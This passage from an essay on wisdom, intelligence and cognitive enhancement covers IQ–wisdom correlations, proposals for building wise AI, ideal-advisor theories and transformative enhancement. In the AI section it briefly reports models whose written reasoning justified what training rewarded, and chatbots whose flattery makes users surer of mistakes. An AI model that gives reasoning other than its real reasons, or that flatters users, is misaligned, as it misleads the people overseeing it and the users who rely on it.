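|---|---|---|
| Berlin test | 0.22 | 67th percentile |
| Grossmann's test | 0.05 (could be chance) | 54th percentile |
| All performance tests | 0.15 | 62nd percentile |
| All questionnaires | 0.03 (could be chance) | 53rd percentile |
| All measures | 0.12 | 59th percentile |

Noise in the tests lowers the measured correlation between intelligence and wisdom, as it does with rationality. Different wisdom measures usually correlate with one another at only 0.2 to 0.4. If 30 percent of the variation in wisdom scores and 80 percent of the variation in intelligence scores reflected real differences, the true correlation would be about 0.23 rather than the measured 0.12. That would put the typical person with an IQ of 130 at the 68th percentile for wisdom, well below the 86th percentile that Burgoyne and colleagues'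 correlation implies for rationality.

The correlation with wisdom also depends on the kind of intelligence. Dong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 for crystallised intelligence (vocabulary and other acquired knowledge), but only 0.07 for fluid intelligence, which includes processing speed, short-term memory and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A drug or implant would be more likely to raise fluid intelligence directly, and a person would then have to use it to learn about life.

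In a summary for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, the same researchers say their earlier work suggests that wisdom requires only average intelligence, and that more makes no difference. If so, enhancement might make only people of below-average intelligence wiser. They also caution that the performance tests measure the advice people give. Nobody knows whether intelligent people who give good advice about a hard dilemma would follow it themselves.

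Grossmann and Ethan Kross found in 2014 that the same people can reason more or less wisely depending on whose problem it is. They asked people to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. Those thinking about the friend were more willing to admit what they didn't know and to consider other points of view. The difference disappeared when people thought about their own case in the third person, as if it were happening to someone else. Changing perspective in this way is much easier than raising someone's IQ, although the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts.

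Age has so far done little for wisdom, so a longer life may not be a better route to it than more intelligence. Torres suggests that people who lived for several centuries would learn from their own mistakes and other people's, but Dong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04 between age and wisdom. Among old people, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.11. Declining health may explain the negative correlation, and a treatment that kept people young might prevent it. But even people who are still healthy in middle age don't seem to gain much wisdom from experience alone.

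It is also unclear whether the tests pick out people with good ends. A group of leading researchers agreed in 2019 to define wisdom as morally grounded reasoning, which includes balancing one's own interests against other people's. *Wisdom and value orientations* compares six measures of wisdom with people's values. Benevolence (concern for the people close to one) and universalism (concern for everyone) were each associated with higher scores on only two of the six. Three measures had no reliable link with any of the values. A calculating person who knew what raters were looking for might score quite well.

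### Building wise machines

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, propose to make AI systems wise by improving their metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. They argue that people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't solve, for instance because two values have no common scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. People handle such problems with rules of thumb and stories about what might happen. But rules of thumb conflict, and a wise person is good at deciding which to follow.

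One of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust people who know more" are both sensible rules, so Daphne must look for missing information, choose between the rules, and check that the resulting decision isn't absurd.

A machine could do something similar by estimating its confidence at set points and thinking again or asking for help whenever the estimate was too low. Johnson and colleagues suggest training a model to recognise when a situation calls for humility, then to act humbly. They would score its reasoning as well as its answers, because poor reasoning may still produce an answer the judge approves of.

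They suspect that giving a machine good habits of thought may work better than trying to give it the right values. People disagree about values, and in a century today's values may look as mistaken as those of a century ago look now. A machine with good habits of thought could avoid actions that might be harmful according to any of several conflicting moral views.

In one example from Johnson and colleagues, Ron, a political consultant, prepares for an election by imagining that his candidate has lost and asking what went wrong. This is excellent metacognition, but it would be equally useful if the candidate planned to abolish elections. By Aristotle's standard, Johnson and colleagues have so far shown only that Ron is clever, not that he is wise. In reply to a similar worry, they say that people with wise metacognition are more concerned with the common good, and that wise machines might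 be too. But that link may exist because people learn humility and concern for others from the same parents and friends, and a machine might learn one without the other. They accept that some of this uncertainty remains. They argue only that trying to build wise AI is better than making AI more capable without making it wiser, and concede that it would add risk compared with halting all progress.

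*Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, a prize-winning essay, argues that wisdom is the wrong goal for early AI systems. It treats wisdom as good intuition, the kind that tells an experienced firefighter to leave a building before she knows why. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, had a network that quickly suggested promising moves but couldn't explain them. People have to take such intuitions on trust because they can't check them as they would an argument, and they shouldn't trust a machine whose aims they aren't sure of. The essay therefore favors a "Peter Singer AI", which works out the implications of common moral beliefs in steps that people can follow, over a "Dalai Lama AI" that offers insights.

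This advice is sound as long as the steps are the machine's real reasons. Howe and Carroll's models also wrote out their reasoning, but used it to justify what training had rewarded. Even accurate steps help only people who can judge them, and a long moral argument can rest on a false premise that every reader accepts. Johnson and colleagues would also reject the definition. They think metacognition would make a machine easier to understand, because a system that monitors its own thinking has something to report. They admit, though, that people may make up the reasons they report afterwards.

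Leong, in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, argues that AI companies should aim for wisdom instead of intelligence, because more intelligence mainly helps reckless people, who race ahead while responsible people are still working out what to do. Reckless people are less likely to want a machine that gives wise advice, and if they had one, it might help them see their own foolishness. Leong imagines people and AI systems improving each other's judgement, because a wiser person is better at telling good advice from bad. This may happen, but flattering chatbots can create the opposite loop, in which each exchange makes a person surer of a mistake. Leong acknowledges that wisdom is harder to train than intelligence, because trainers can teach intelligence using problems with known solutions.

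### Asking a better version of oneself

If nobody can agree on what wisdom requires, we might ask what we ourselves would want if we reasoned perfectly. Peter Railton developed a version of this idea in 1986. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, an imaginary version of him who knows all the relevant facts and reasons without error, would want him to drink clear fluids. Railton holds that what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, rather than what Lonnie-Plus, who isn't ill, would want for himself.

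In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed something similar for all of humanity, as a goal for a superintelligent machine. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up closer together. It would act on those wishes only where they agreed. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Cognitive enhancement offers more knowledge and faster thinking. Yudkowsky evidently did not expect these to be enough, since he also included becoming more the people we wish we were, which is closer to moral enhancement.

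Nobody knows how much people would agree if their wishes were improved. Americans who know the most science disagree with each other the most about climate change, although people who knew everything might not. If the farmers' improved selves still disagreed about the water, the machine would have no shared wish to act on.

David Sobel raised a different problem in 1994. An adviser comparing all the lives I could lead must know what each is like from the inside, and one mind may not be able to hold all of that knowledge at once. For example, a woman who has spent her life in one village may never have wondered about living anywhere else. Not knowing the alternatives is part of what her life is like, but her adviser has to know them to compare. If the adviser lives each life in turn and forgets it before the next, she must still compare them all at the end, and it isn't clear that she can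 do that without losing what some of them were like. Sobel also pointed out that an adviser with a perfect mind might see my life much as I would see a future with severe brain damage, and might conclude that I would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati asked in 1995 why anyone should take advice from a fully informed version of themselves. To understand everything about every life he could lead, Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed Lonnie, would need sympathies and interests that Lonnie lacks. Those changes may make him less like Lonnie than Lonnie's brother is, and Lonnie wouldn't normally let his brother decide what is good for him.

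These objections are strongest against the idea of complete knowledge. Lonnie needs only one more fact to choose the right drink, and learning it won't change who he is. The villager could get useful advice from a friend who moved away and came back. A slightly better informed version of oneself is a good guide to many ordinary decisions, but the more that version has changed, the harder its authority is to defend.

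### Choosing to become someone else

A person might want to become a better version of herself instead of just asking one for advice. Vukov (2021), in *Rationality and Cognitive Enhancement*, argues that it is never rational to choose massive cognitive enhancement for oneself. He relies on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which a person can't properly imagine until she has had it and which may change what she cares about. For example, someone blind from birth can't know what it will be like to see.

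Suppose a surgeon offers a woman an operation that will make her a hundred times better at reasoning. To calculate its expected utility, she needs a score for how good it would be to live with such a mind. Vukov argues that she could base her choice on what that life would feel like, but she can't know this in advance. She could instead base it on other things, such as her salary or the discoveries she would make, but nobody should decide to change her whole mental life without considering what it will be like to live it. Lyreskog and Alex McKeown likewise doubt that anyone can make an informed, rational decision to undergo such a transformative enhancement.

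She could ask people who have already had the operation. But even if they all said they were delighted, they would be judging by values the operation may have given them. Sotala's digital woman, who made herself believe that her dying friends were always alive, might also say she was delighted.

She may not need an exact score, though. Suppose she wants the operation in order to find a cure for her daughter's disease, and values the cure at 100. If she were sure that the experience of having the new mind would be worth between −10 and 10, she should have the operation as long as it was likely enough to lead to the cure. So Vukov's argument depends on how wide the range is. She could reasonably estimate the range for a modest enhancement from her own best and worst days, but she has little idea what it would be for a mind a hundred times better than her own. With such a mind, she might no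 longer care much about her daughter.

McDonald (2022), in *The Prudential Rationality of Radical Cognitive Enhancement*, draws the milder conclusion that small enhancements serve our interests but sufficiently large ones probably harm them, partly because they would damage our relationships. For example, a person who became a hundred times better at reasoning might no longer find her friends' conversation interesting.

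One could try to get around both arguments by taking many small steps. At each step the woman could imagine the next version of herself well enough to choose it, and after a hundred steps she might have become someone she would never have agreed to be at the start. Most people change in this way between the ages of ten and forty without thinking they have been irrational, but they have no choice about growing up. The woman could stop after any step, though the latest version of her would make that decision, with whatever values the earlier steps had left her.

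Vukov allows that choosing massive enhancement for someone else, such as one's child, may be different. He argues that such a choice can be rational or moral, but not both. Parents who choose among embryos today don't face this dilemma, since they can expect a gain of only about three IQ points.
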